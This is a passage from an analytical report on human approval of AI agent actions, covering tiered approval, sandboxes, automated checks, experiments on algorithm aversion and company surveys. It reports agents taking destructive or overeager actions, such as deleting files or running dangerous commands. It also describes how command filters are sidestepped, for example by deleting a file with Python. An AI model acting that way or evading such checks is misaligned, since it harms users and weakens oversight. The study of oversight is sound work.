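The obvious remedy is tiered approval, in which a person approves only irreversible or costly actions and the agent takes the rest alone. As a rough rule from the decision model, reviewing an action is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, *qdL*, exceeds the cost of review, *C*. At $50 an hour, twenty seconds of a reviewer's time costs about $0.28. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer stops 80% of those, approval is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $350. If the reviewer stops only 20%, the threshold rises to about $1,400.

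This calculation leaves out the agent's lost time. Including it would raise the threshold further. The calculation also holds the reviewer's attention fixed. If people pay more attention when they get fewer requests, cutting the trivial ones should make the remaining approvals more useful.

Tiered approval could remove nearly all the delay. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents that other developers had built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those actions needed approval, the forty-action task would take about 206 seconds on average, and a person would approve an action about once every three tasks. Anthropic's estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions, often without information about the wider system. Reversible mistakes can also be hard to fix. Zhong and colleagues found that in 29% of cases with a known outcome,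 the user could recover only with substantial effort.

Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. At Nuro and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, engineers keep control of what the agent sends to other people. Zhou had earlier built a tool that approved the roughly 90% of actions that were routine and sent the sensitive ones to a person. With that tool, the task in the formula above would take 280 seconds. Anthropic chose these customers for their enthusiasm, so their practices show what is possible but may not be typical.

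Tiered approval works only if the software can identify dangerous actions, and it often can't. Products usually sort commands by their text, but different commands can have the same effect. A rule that requires approval for the standard delete command won't stop an agent that deletes the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues traced 52 reports partly to such filters. Users may not want to do the sorting either. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants could set standing rules in advance and chose "ask" for most of them.

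Another way to reduce approval requests is to have the person approve a plan at the start instead of each step. This lets them see how the steps fit together. If reading the plan takes two minutes, the forty-action task takes 320 seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval methods, places plans among the most informative things a product can show. Most products instead ask about one command at a time and show only its raw text. However, a plan describes intentions, so a user may approve a plan to "remove unused files" even though they would have refused to delete the particular files the agent picks.

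Users can also review an agent's work at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as with the usual arrangement, and needed fewer answers from the user. On eleven tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. This works well for files but can't recall an email or make an agent forget a password, so the system still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files. Users may also dislike leaving all review to the end. In another experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred to confirm partway through.

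A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and services. It limits the damage an agent can do instead of checking its actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment. But sandboxes take work to maintain, because every new capability needs configuring. They also block legitimate work, and many products then offer to run the blocked command outside the sandbox. According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off, which is another form of approval fatigue. Even inside the sandbox, an agent can still delete the project it is working on.

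Software can approve an agent's actions in place of a person. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, its automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones that overeager agents had attempted.

### Should the law require approval of every action?

In its February study, Anthropic argues that it is too early for policymakers to prescribe how people supervise agents. It says a requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its main evidence is that experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. It would rather policymakers ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters.

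The claim about friction is convincing, since universal approval made the task in the example above take five times as long. The claim about safety is less convincing. Experienced users' choices show that they don't think approval is worth their time, but they could be wrong, or could be ignoring harm to others. Interruption also requires someone to be watching and to react before the damage is done, and nobody was watching Zhou's agent at three in the morning.

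Evidence about programmers may not fully carry over to other work, because software is unusually easy to test before release. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, and that people in those fields may shift away from approval more slowly or in a different way.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code, which is more useful to customers when it stops less often. It advertises that, among its business customers, users of the automated check ship about 25% more code changes than others, though people who chose the check may have been more productive anyway. Outsiders also can't inspect the usage data behind Anthropic's argument. None of this makes the argument wrong, and the February study openly states its limitations, but a regulator would be unwise to settle the question on Anthropic's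 figures alone.

Few laws require human approval of every action an agent takes, which is what Anthropic argues against. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is already close to what Anthropic recommends. Under California's health insurance law, a physician must make the decision to refuse treatment but need not approve each step the software takes in assembling the patient's file. Anthropic's objection has little force against a rule about one consequential decision.

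The main reply to Anthropic is that users who switch off the prompts also lose the check. A bored reviewer who stops one harmful action in ten still prevents more harm than no reviewer. If a mandate took away the option to bypass approval, the users behind that quarter of Claude Code sessions would have to answer the prompts again. They might well answer carelessly, and the law would then add a little safety while taking up a lot of their time. Whether that is worth it depends partly on who gets hurt. Developers who turn off approval put their own code at risk, but a leak from the same machine can also expose the records of customers who never agreed to that risk.

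Mitchell and colleagues would also dispute that people inevitably get bored with approving actions. They argue that the design of current agents makes oversight harder, and that developers should treat overseers' needs as equal in importance to the agent's capability. On this view, Anthropic has measured how people respond to the prompts it designed, and people might respond better to better prompts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products show more clearly what the consequences of an action are and whether the user can reverse it. A warning that a command will permanently delete 4,000 files would surely get more attention than the command's raw text.

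A narrower mandate would avoid most of the delay. If the law required approval only for irreversible actions, and these were 0.8% of the total, the forty-action task would take about six seconds longer on average than with no approval. Regulators would still have to define "irreversible" in a way that software could apply.

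## Whether human sign-off makes people more willing to use automated systems

An approval requirement can slow an agent down and still bring it more users, if enough people would otherwise refuse to use it. The argument that it does so has three steps:

1. People avoid automated systems that they can't correct.
2. The power to change or veto the output removes some of this reluctance.
3. So requiring a human role raises use.

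The first step is true only of some people and some tasks. Experiments support the second fairly well. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because people who like being able to intervene may dislike having to approve everything. "Use" here means how widely people adopt automated systems, not how much autonomy they give them.

### Do people avoid systems they can't correct?

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that they know makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a person would. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Most chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. People who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had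 also seen it do better than the human.

On this evidence, people object to automation they have seen fail, not to automation in general. A firm might therefore readily adopt a payments agent but drop it after its first wrong payment.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found no aversion to using a statistical model. They asked 292 people, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict the percentile ranks of American high-school students on a maths test. Participants could take their estimates from the model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Even those who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time.

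The two findings are compatible. Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback during the experiment, so participants never saw the model fail. Participants also chose between a model and a stranger, whereas the earlier experiment asked people to give up their own forecasts. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may be attachment to one's own judgement. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they could modify them.

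People have more to worry about when a system acts than when it only makes a forecast. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor from a test account. Afterwards, the students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 out of 5, the lowest for any task, and their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65, the highest. Students regretted actions that the agent took without showing them first, even when they thought the result was good.

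Checking which file to hand in for a grade was a higher-stakes task, but the students could verify the answer and didn't respond the same way. People may mind most about irreversible actions that others will see. The study had only 20 students and no group whose agent always asked for approval first, so it can't show that approval would have made anyone use the agent more.

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that people avoid delegating risky actions to an AI assistant. The study had 73 undergraduates manage the users and posts of a website, 50 of them with an assistant that could create, edit and delete records. Participants did not use the assistant least for deletions, as they would have if they were holding back from risky actions. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per editing task, and the differences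 between types of task were not statistically significant. About half of the variation in use came from differences between people. Dizon and colleagues also told half of those with the assistant to rely on it as much as possible, which raised its use only modestly.

The experiment is a weak test of the first step because the researchers built the website for it, so a wrong deletion probably had no consequences for the students. Counting messages also doesn't show how carefully people wrote them. But the large differences between people matter for any approval requirement, because a rule that makes reluctant users more willing to use an agent also applies to users who were never reluctant.

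### How much control people need

Dietvorst and colleagues tested the second step with the forecasting task that Sele and Chugunova later borrowed. Participants predicted the test percentiles of 20 students from nine facts about each, and earned more money for accurate forecasts. They chose between using their own forecasts and a model's, after being told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

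| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory study | Chose the model, online study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

The laboratory study had 288 participants, including a group that saw the model's forecasts without having to choose. The online study had 816.

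In the laboratory, letting people change the model's forecasts more than doubled the share who chose the model. Online, people who could move a forecast by only two percentiles chose the model about as often as those who could move it by ten. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, so participants limited to two could hardly have expected to correct its mistakes. They moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average, less than they were allowed to. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control.

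People's willingness to use a system may be a poor measure of how much their control over it achieves. If a two-percentile adjustment reassures people as much as a ten-percentile one, requiring approval from a reviewer with almost no power might reassure them too.

A third study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasts after people see how well their forecasts did. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied, thought more highly of it relative to their own forecasting, and were more likely to choose it again. So control over the model seems to help with the problem in the earlier experiment, where people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it fail.

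Sele and Chugunova found a smaller effect. When participants could adjust the estimates, the share of choices that went to the model rose seven percentage points, from 66% to 73%, compared with 21 to 44 points in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Sele and Chugunova's participants liked the model more to begin with, which left less room for a rise. People in the adjustable group also knew that 40% of the time they would get the source they hadn't chosen, so they had less reason to choose carefully.

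The two teams also found opposite effects on accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants forecast better when they could adjust the model. Sele and Chugunova's participants did slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4. They adjusted 63% of the estimates, but they were less likely to change one that was badly wrong (60%) than one closer to the truth (64%).

A little algebra explains how control can help in one case and hurt in the other. Let *u*₀ be the share of people who use a system they can't change and *u*₁ the share who use it when they can. Suppose the system's error is smaller than the alternative's by *g*, and people's adjustments add *t* to it. Control then lowers the average error if

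(*u*₁ − *u*₀)*g* > *u*₁*t*.

The left side is the benefit of getting more people to use the better system, and the right side is the damage they do once they use it. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, *g* was zero because the model and the other person were equally accurate, so more use of the model brought no benefit to offset the damage.

Suppose adjustments always add 0.6 percentiles of error, the difference that Sele and Chugunova found. If control raises use from 32% to 76%, as in the laboratory study, it improves overall accuracy when the system's average error is at least about one percentile lower than the alternative's. If control raises use from 66% to 73%, the system's error has to be more than six percentiles lower. Giving people control is therefore worthwhile when many of them would otherwise reject a much better system, but not when most would have used it anyway.

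These participants were all forecasting test results and could lose at most a bonus of 15 Swiss francs by forecasting badly. A firm deciding whether to let an agent handle its payments has far more at stake and may want more than token control before it agrees.

### When somebody else has the final say

Sign-off can also increase the use of automated systems by reassuring people other than the approver. A bank's customers, for example, can't correct its software, but they may care whether an employee has looked at its output.

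Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained an AI model to predict which personal loans would default. Then 27 of the bank's advisers assessed loans, saw the model's risk ratings and gave their final recommendations. In 30% of cases, the advisers disagreed with the model about whether to invest. The accuracy of their advice differed from the model's by about three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

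The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest in each of ten loans and decided twice, before and after receiving advice. At least a tenth of the customers, chosen by lottery, received the real proceeds of one of their decisions.

Customers told that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice more than those told it came from AI alone. The difference was 15.5 percentage points after the researchers controlled for customers' first decisions and other factors. It was 21.3 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points for safer ones. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without.

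One explanation is that customers expected a banker and an AI together to give better advice than either alone. The researchers tested this by giving another group the same joint advice but presenting it as the banker's own. These customers followed it about as closely as those told it came from both, so that expectation doesn't seem to be why customers followed the joint advice.

An online follow-up, with 87 people in the analysis, also provided evidence against the idea that people follow advice more when a human is involved because they expect it to be better. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time, but people followed it about seven percentage points more when a banker had taken part. Their earlier expectations of each adviser's accuracy did not explain the gap. They had guessed that a banker working alone would be right less than 70% of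 the time.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser. A banker's involvement raised this trust among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, and people with more of it followed the advice more. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The study measured trust with two survey questions that participants answered after making their decisions, so following the advice could have increased their trust rather than resulted from it.

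If they are right, a bank could have a commercial reason to keep a banker involved even if the banker adds nothing to accuracy. Customers also gained in this study, where seven of the ten recommendations were right. The researchers estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher with a banker involved, on a logarithmic measure that gives heavy weight to large losses. They warn that the same reassurance would lead customers to follow bad advice.

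The customers were deciding whether to follow advice, not whether to use the service, and they didn't pay for the banker's time. A bank that charged for that time or made people wait for it might lose some of the customers the banker reassured.

### What people say they want from agents

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about handing tasks to AI agents. Each respondent judged nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from travel booking to emotional support. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.02 for an agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an agent working together. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

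Survey respondents who trusted the agent more also wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust was associated with almost half a point more on the scale of desired automation, after controlling for other factors. If sign-off raises trust in an agent, it might also raise use. But how much collaboration respondents thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they wanted to automate, so the survey provides no direct evidence that keeping a person involved makes people hand over more.

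In only 8.8% of the usable written answers did respondents explicitly keep review, approval or the final decision for a person. One wanted an agent that books appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In 48% of the answers, respondents asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action itself. Demand for approval is probably higher than 8.8%, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people who took approval for granted had no reason to mention it.

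People may also want approval more once they have seen an agent act. In the survey, respondents wanted full automation most often for communication (25% of answers). But the students who had just watched OpenClaw email a professor strongly wanted it to ask first. The comparison is loose because the survey's communication category covered five different tasks and 62% of its respondents had a positive or very positive attitude to AI. Still, people who are only imagining an agent may not think of the emails they would want to stop.

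### Optional control and compulsory approval

When human control is optional, a person can step in, but the system can finish without them, so the control takes no time unless someone uses it. Compulsory approval takes time for every action because the system can't finish until the person has acted.

The forecasting experiments mostly leave out the effort of approving actions. In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people typed in a forecast for all 20 students even if they had chosen a model they couldn't change, so having control meant no extra work. Sele and Chugunova filled in the estimate in advance, so a participant who was happy with it could just submit it. These experiments can't show how many people would give up on a system that made them approve forty actions per task.

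Suppose that 40 of 100 firms would use an agent with no human role, and another 30 would use it only if they could step in. Optional control then raises adoption from 40 firms to 70. If having to approve every action would put off 15 of the 40 and 10 of the 30, compulsory approval leaves 45 users, slightly more than with no human role but far fewer than with optional control. If it would put off 25 of the 40 instead of 15, only 35 firms would use the agent, fewer than with no human role. An experiment that compares only optional control with no control would find the same increase in both cases, so it can't show whether compulsory approval raises or lowers adoption.

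Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, came closer to testing compulsory approval. They randomly assigned 450 people in the United States to versions of an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The participants had supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know. One version needed approval for every message, another asked only when it detected sensitive information, and a third sent everything without asking.

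Participants who had to approve every message did not trust the agent significantly more than those whose agent never asked, nor were they significantly more willing to use it. Participants whose agent asked selectively trusted it more than those whose agent always asked. They also felt more in control, although they made fewer decisions, and were better at noticing when a message gave away private information. All versions of the agent used the same system for detecting and flagging sensitive information, so the benefit probably came from asking only when something was at stake.

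These results count against the third step in its simple form, but they don't refute it. The selective version still required approval for the risky messages. It resembles the tiered approval that some firms already use to save time, and the experiment suggests that people may also trust an agent more under tiered approval than when they must approve everything. However, selective approval did not significantly raise people's willingness to use the agent overall. Each of the nine groups had only 50 people, and the groups also differed in how much personal data the agent could see, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A session of about fifteen minutes is also too short to show whether people would tire of approving messages and stop using the agent.

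Many approval prompts for agents offer only "accept" or "reject", a bare veto that Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, Sele and Chugunova, and Zhang and colleagues all let people alter the output, and none tested a bare veto. The success of the two-percentile adjustment suggests that a veto alone might be reassuring enough.

A firm's own staff should usually be more willing to use an agent if they can step in when they want to than if they must approve its actions, because those who want to check can do so and the rest lose no time. Many Claude Code users chose this arrangement themselves by switching off the approval prompts and continuing to use the agent.

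Customers, by contrast, can't see whether an employee has stepped in. The savings bank's customers heard that a banker had worked with the AI on the advice, which is closer to sign-off on every recommendation than to an option to step in that the banker might never use. A legal requirement would let every bank say the same and give customers more reason to believe it. A bank that customers already trust could probably get much of the benefit without a law by having a banker make the final recommendation and telling customers so.

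## What company surveys show

Company surveys complement the experiments because their respondents work at organisations that use real agents. Surveys published around 2026 support three findings: most companies have people approve at least some of what their agents do, many leaders name unclear approval rules as a barrier to using agents, and companies with better controls report better results. All three could be true whether approval slows adoption, speeds it up or makes no difference.

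### How common approval is

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on the programming website's late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Some 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

The growth figure is uncertain, though. The 31% comes from Stack Overflow's annual survey, whose respondents chose to answer and are not a random sample of developers (Our World in Data, 2026). The share who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%. That is odd in a year when agents spread so quickly, and suggests that the two years' surveys reached different kinds of people.

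Companies differ a lot in how much of their AI agents' work people approve. Zapier, which sells automation software, commissioned a survey in July 2026 of 518 US executives at companies with at least 100 employees and a formal AI policy. Of these executives, 26% said people approve every action they can feasibly review, 29% said people approve most actions, 30% said people step in only for high-stakes actions, and 15% said nobody approves anything (Gillespie, 2026, *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*).

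So 85% of these companies keep some human approval. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a poll of 202 AI decision-makers at large public companies by the accounting and consulting firm EY. Among those using agents, coincidentally also 85% said some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. Both findings can be true, because a company can let an agent answer routine customer questions unsupervised and still require human approval for every refund.

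Two other results seem to conflict in the same way. HFS Research, in partnership with the outsourcing company Genpact, surveyed 545 executives and found that nearly 80% run agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people still approving key decisions. But *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. More than half told the research firm Vanson Bourne that their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. That survey covered five categories of AI, including chatbots and predictive analytics, and much of that software isn't an autonomous agent. Pogorelec names no sponsor, but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consulting firm.

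*Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, a 2026 study by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. The figure comes from a survey of 919 leaders responsible for agents. They are unlikely to know the true share, since few companies can have counted every decision their agents make. People may also verify a decision after the agent has acted on it, which is not an approval requirement.

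### A sharp swing in one month

The technology news site VentureBeat asks readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live systems after automated tests but no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75% of organisations deploying agents in July either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

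VentureBeat's August survey was small. It had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents, so the 56% is about 66 people and the 42% about 49. If July's survey was as large, chance would rarely produce a 19-point difference between two random samples. But these samples weren't random, because the respondents chose to take part. VentureBeat also surveyed a separate group each month, so the results don't show whether any organisation changed its policy.

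Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of the August respondents, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share doesn't explain the drop, though other differences between the groups might. The figure had also changed a lot between June and July. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* puts it at 66% for June. The June figure may include organisations without agents, in which case the comparable figure for August is 47%. Large companies rarely rewrite their rules for live systems this quickly.

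The 56% also combines the 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes with the 24% who were still building towards them. The share of respondents who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August.

If companies did turn towards approval, they were giving agents less autonomy or planning to, but they could have been using more agents or fewer. Failures could also lead a company both to require more approval and to postpone its next agent, in which case approval would appear to slow adoption even if it had no effect. Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

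### What leaders mean by a barrier

In Dynatrace's survey, 45% of leaders said one barrier was the difficulty of defining when agents can act alone and when they need approval. Slightly more named security, privacy and compliance (52%) and the technical challenge of managing agents at scale (51%).

The 45% reflects difficulty deciding what agents may do, not opposition to human approval. A retailer that can't decide whether its agent may issue refunds, for example, could settle the question by requiring a person to approve refunds over $100 or by requiring no approval at all. A clear enough legal requirement might even help these companies.

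Many companies that lack mature governance of AI agents still plan to use them. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for *State of AI in the Enterprise*, published in January 2026. Of these leaders, 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, but only 21% said their companies had mature governance of agents, which includes clear rules about which decisions need human approval. At least 53% therefore expected this level of use at companies that did not yet have mature governance, although some may have planned to fix the governance first.

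Complaints about delay are even more common. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) covers a survey of 1,200 decision-makers that OneTrust, which sells governance software, ran with Sapio Research in June and July 2026. Of these, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year. A company with many projects will nearly always have had at least one delay. For example, if a company has twenty projects and each independently has a 15% chance of a delay, the chance of at least one delay is

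1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%.

So OneTrust could have got this result even if 85% of projects had gone ahead without any trouble.

Governance reviews are also often about whether to start a project, whereas an approval requirement applies to an agent's actions. A company might spend six months authorising an agent and then let it act without approval. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% of respondents said AI initiatives need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both, so they were not asking to get rid of approval.

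IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) comes closer to the question of approving actions. IBM, which sells governance software, surveyed 1,667 heads of AI and similar executives between April and June 2026 with the research firm Oxford Economics. Three-quarters said that governance, risk or compliance delays "AI-driven action", but this figure doesn't separate sign-off from other compliance work.

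When governance is slow, people may use AI without approval instead of waiting. A third of OneTrust's respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. In an EY survey that EconoTimes also covers, 47% of senior AI executives said their organisation had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment. A company's official count of its agents would probably miss those that employees use without permission.

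### Better controls and better results

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) announced the results of a survey by EY and Oxford Economics. EconoTimes reports that 41% of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6%, or about 105 respondents, had what EY considers full controls, meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. So at least 35% of respondents let agents make or approve material decisions without full controls.

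Among respondents with full controls, 64% named time or cost savings as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the rest. Among organisations that had seen an incorrect agent action, 77% of those with full controls said they had stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest.

EY doesn't mention approval in its definition of full controls, and organisations with these controls were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54%, compared with 33% of the rest). IBM found something similar in a group of AI leaders whose organisations report stronger results. They were nearly four times as likely as others to say they could quickly pause or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations, yet 96% of them said AI outputs can trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the others. If these controls do improve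 results, they may do so partly by letting companies require approval less often, which would be a poor argument for making approval compulsory.

Well-run companies probably have both better controls and better results, so the controls themselves may not have improved anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls have no effect. Of 100 well-run companies, 80 have good controls, and 60% succeed with agents with or without them. Of 100 badly run companies, 20 have good controls, and 20% succeed either way. Then 52% of the companies with good controls succeed, compared with 28% of those without. That 24-point gap is about as large as the gap in savings that EY found.

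Caution could bias a comparison in the other direction. A cautious bank might require approval for everything and also adopt agents slowly, so approval would look like the cause of the delay in a survey. Success could also come before the controls, if companies whose agents work well have more money to spend on monitoring them.

A correlation in Zapier's survey is even harder to interpret. Among executives whose companies had suffered from using AI without human review, 49% said their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of the others. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight may lead to rubber-stamping, or that companies that watch AI closely notice more problems. Companies may also have added oversight after something went wrong, then found it excessive. Gillespie also claims that companies approving every feasible action don't get better output than those approving only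 high-stakes actions, but gives no output figures for either group.

### Who answered and who paid

Many of these surveys leave out companies that decided not to use agents, which matter most for measuring breadth of adoption. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed 501 US leaders between April and June 2026, all at organisations that were at least piloting agents. Some 70% didn't feel they could trust and govern agents, but their organisations were trying them anyway. A company that had rejected agents because approval would cost too much could not have taken part. Dynatrace likewise surveyed only people responsible for developing or implementing agents.

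Most of the sponsors also have something to sell. Dynatrace sells monitoring, Zapier has a feature that pauses automated work for human approval, and EY and Deloitte sell advice. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells an automation platform, sponsored an earlier survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. In that survey, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025).

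Sponsors can influence the results without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and the headlines. Most would profit if readers concluded that companies should use agents and buy tools to control them. A sponsor without that interest might have asked how many agents companies had abandoned because approval took too long.

Leaders' stated trust in agents is also a poor guide to whether their companies use them. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents play some role in decisions at their organisations, but only 66% said they trust agents. More than a fifth must therefore work at organisations where agents they don't trust help to make decisions.

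The AI Act's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so these surveys mostly measure approval that companies chose for themselves. Other laws have some influence, and 66% of the companies in Zapier's survey set their approval policies around regulatory or compliance requirements. But a company that is free to choose will add approval where it expects a benefit, whereas a mandate mainly affects companies that wouldn't otherwise have added it. The effect of a law could therefore differ from the effect of voluntary approval, even if the surveys measured the latter perfectly.

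### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers have about a year to prepare a better study. They could compare high-risk uses of agents, such as screening job applicants, with uses outside the Act's list, such as processing invoices. They would do this for companies inside and outside the EU, before and after 2 December 2027. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of companies that use agents for each task:

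| Companies and task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, screening applicants | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| EU, processing invoices | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Outside the EU, screening applicants | 35% | 50% | +15 |
| Outside the EU, processing invoices | 45% | 62% | +17 |

In the EU, the use of agents for screening grew seven points less than their use for invoices. Part of that difference might arise because screening is harder to automate, and outside the EU it also grew more slowly, by two points. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the estimated effect of the Act's duties:

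(8 − 15) − (15 − 17) = −5 percentage points

A positive number would mean that the duties had sped up adoption. The estimate is correct only if, without the Act, the gap between the two tasks would have changed by the same amount inside and outside the EU. Researchers could make this assumption more credible by measuring use several times before December 2027 and checking that the gaps were changing in parallel.

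The table covers only breadth. To measure autonomy, researchers would also need the share of agents' actions that took effect without approval, preferably from the agents' logs rather than managers' guesses.

Such a study would have to be much larger than any of the surveys above. Researchers would need about 6,000 companies for each of the eight percentages in the table, or nearly 50,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes a separate random sample for each percentage. They could use far fewer companies if they followed the same ones over time and asked each about both tasks.

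Companies' early reactions could distort the before-and-after comparison. Some will change their agents before the deadline, and others began preparing for the original date in August 2026. The exemption for existing systems could also cause a rush of launches in November 2027, which would raise the figure for the period before the deadline and make later growth look slow. Researchers should therefore start measuring well before the deadline and track exempt systems separately. EU legislators could move the date again.

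The Act could also affect the comparison groups. A multinational might apply the EU's rules to its hiring agents everywhere, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. A European company that gave up on a hiring agent might spend the money on an invoice agent instead, which would make the effect look larger. New laws outside the EU could change hiring there at the same time. Providers might also relabel their hiring agents as document sorters to claim an exemption. Researchers who relied on the labels would miss these agents, so they should classify agents by what they do.

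Even a successful study would measure the combined effect of all the high-risk duties, including risk management and technical documentation. Few of those duties involve human approval, and the GDPR already restricts fully automated hiring, so the effect of approval alone might be too small to separate from the rest.

California's health insurance law would give a clearer test, because it requires a physician or another competent licensed health professional to decide any refusal of care on medical grounds. Researchers could compare insurers there with insurers in states that had no such law, before and after it took effect in January 2025. They could also compare refusals with approvals within each state, since Californian insurers seem free to automate approvals. But they would need the insurers' internal records, and agents were probably still rare in the industry before 2025.

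## Whether the person who approves catches errors

Company surveys show how often people approve what agents do, but not what share of bad actions they stop. In the decision model, that share is *d*, and the agent that pays invoices is worth using only if *d* is above 0.7. In experiments, reviewers readily catch obvious failures but miss many subtler ones.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

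Suppose the invoice agent drafts a payment and adds a note that the bank details match the supplier's records. The clerk who approves payments can see on the same screen that they don't match, but automation bias leads the clerk to trust the note and approve the payment.

A clerk who has approved three hundred correct drafts in a row may stop opening the invoices. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly because it usually works. Highlighting mismatched bank details would do little for a clerk who clicks "approve" without looking, though it might help one who looks at the screen but trusts the agent too much.

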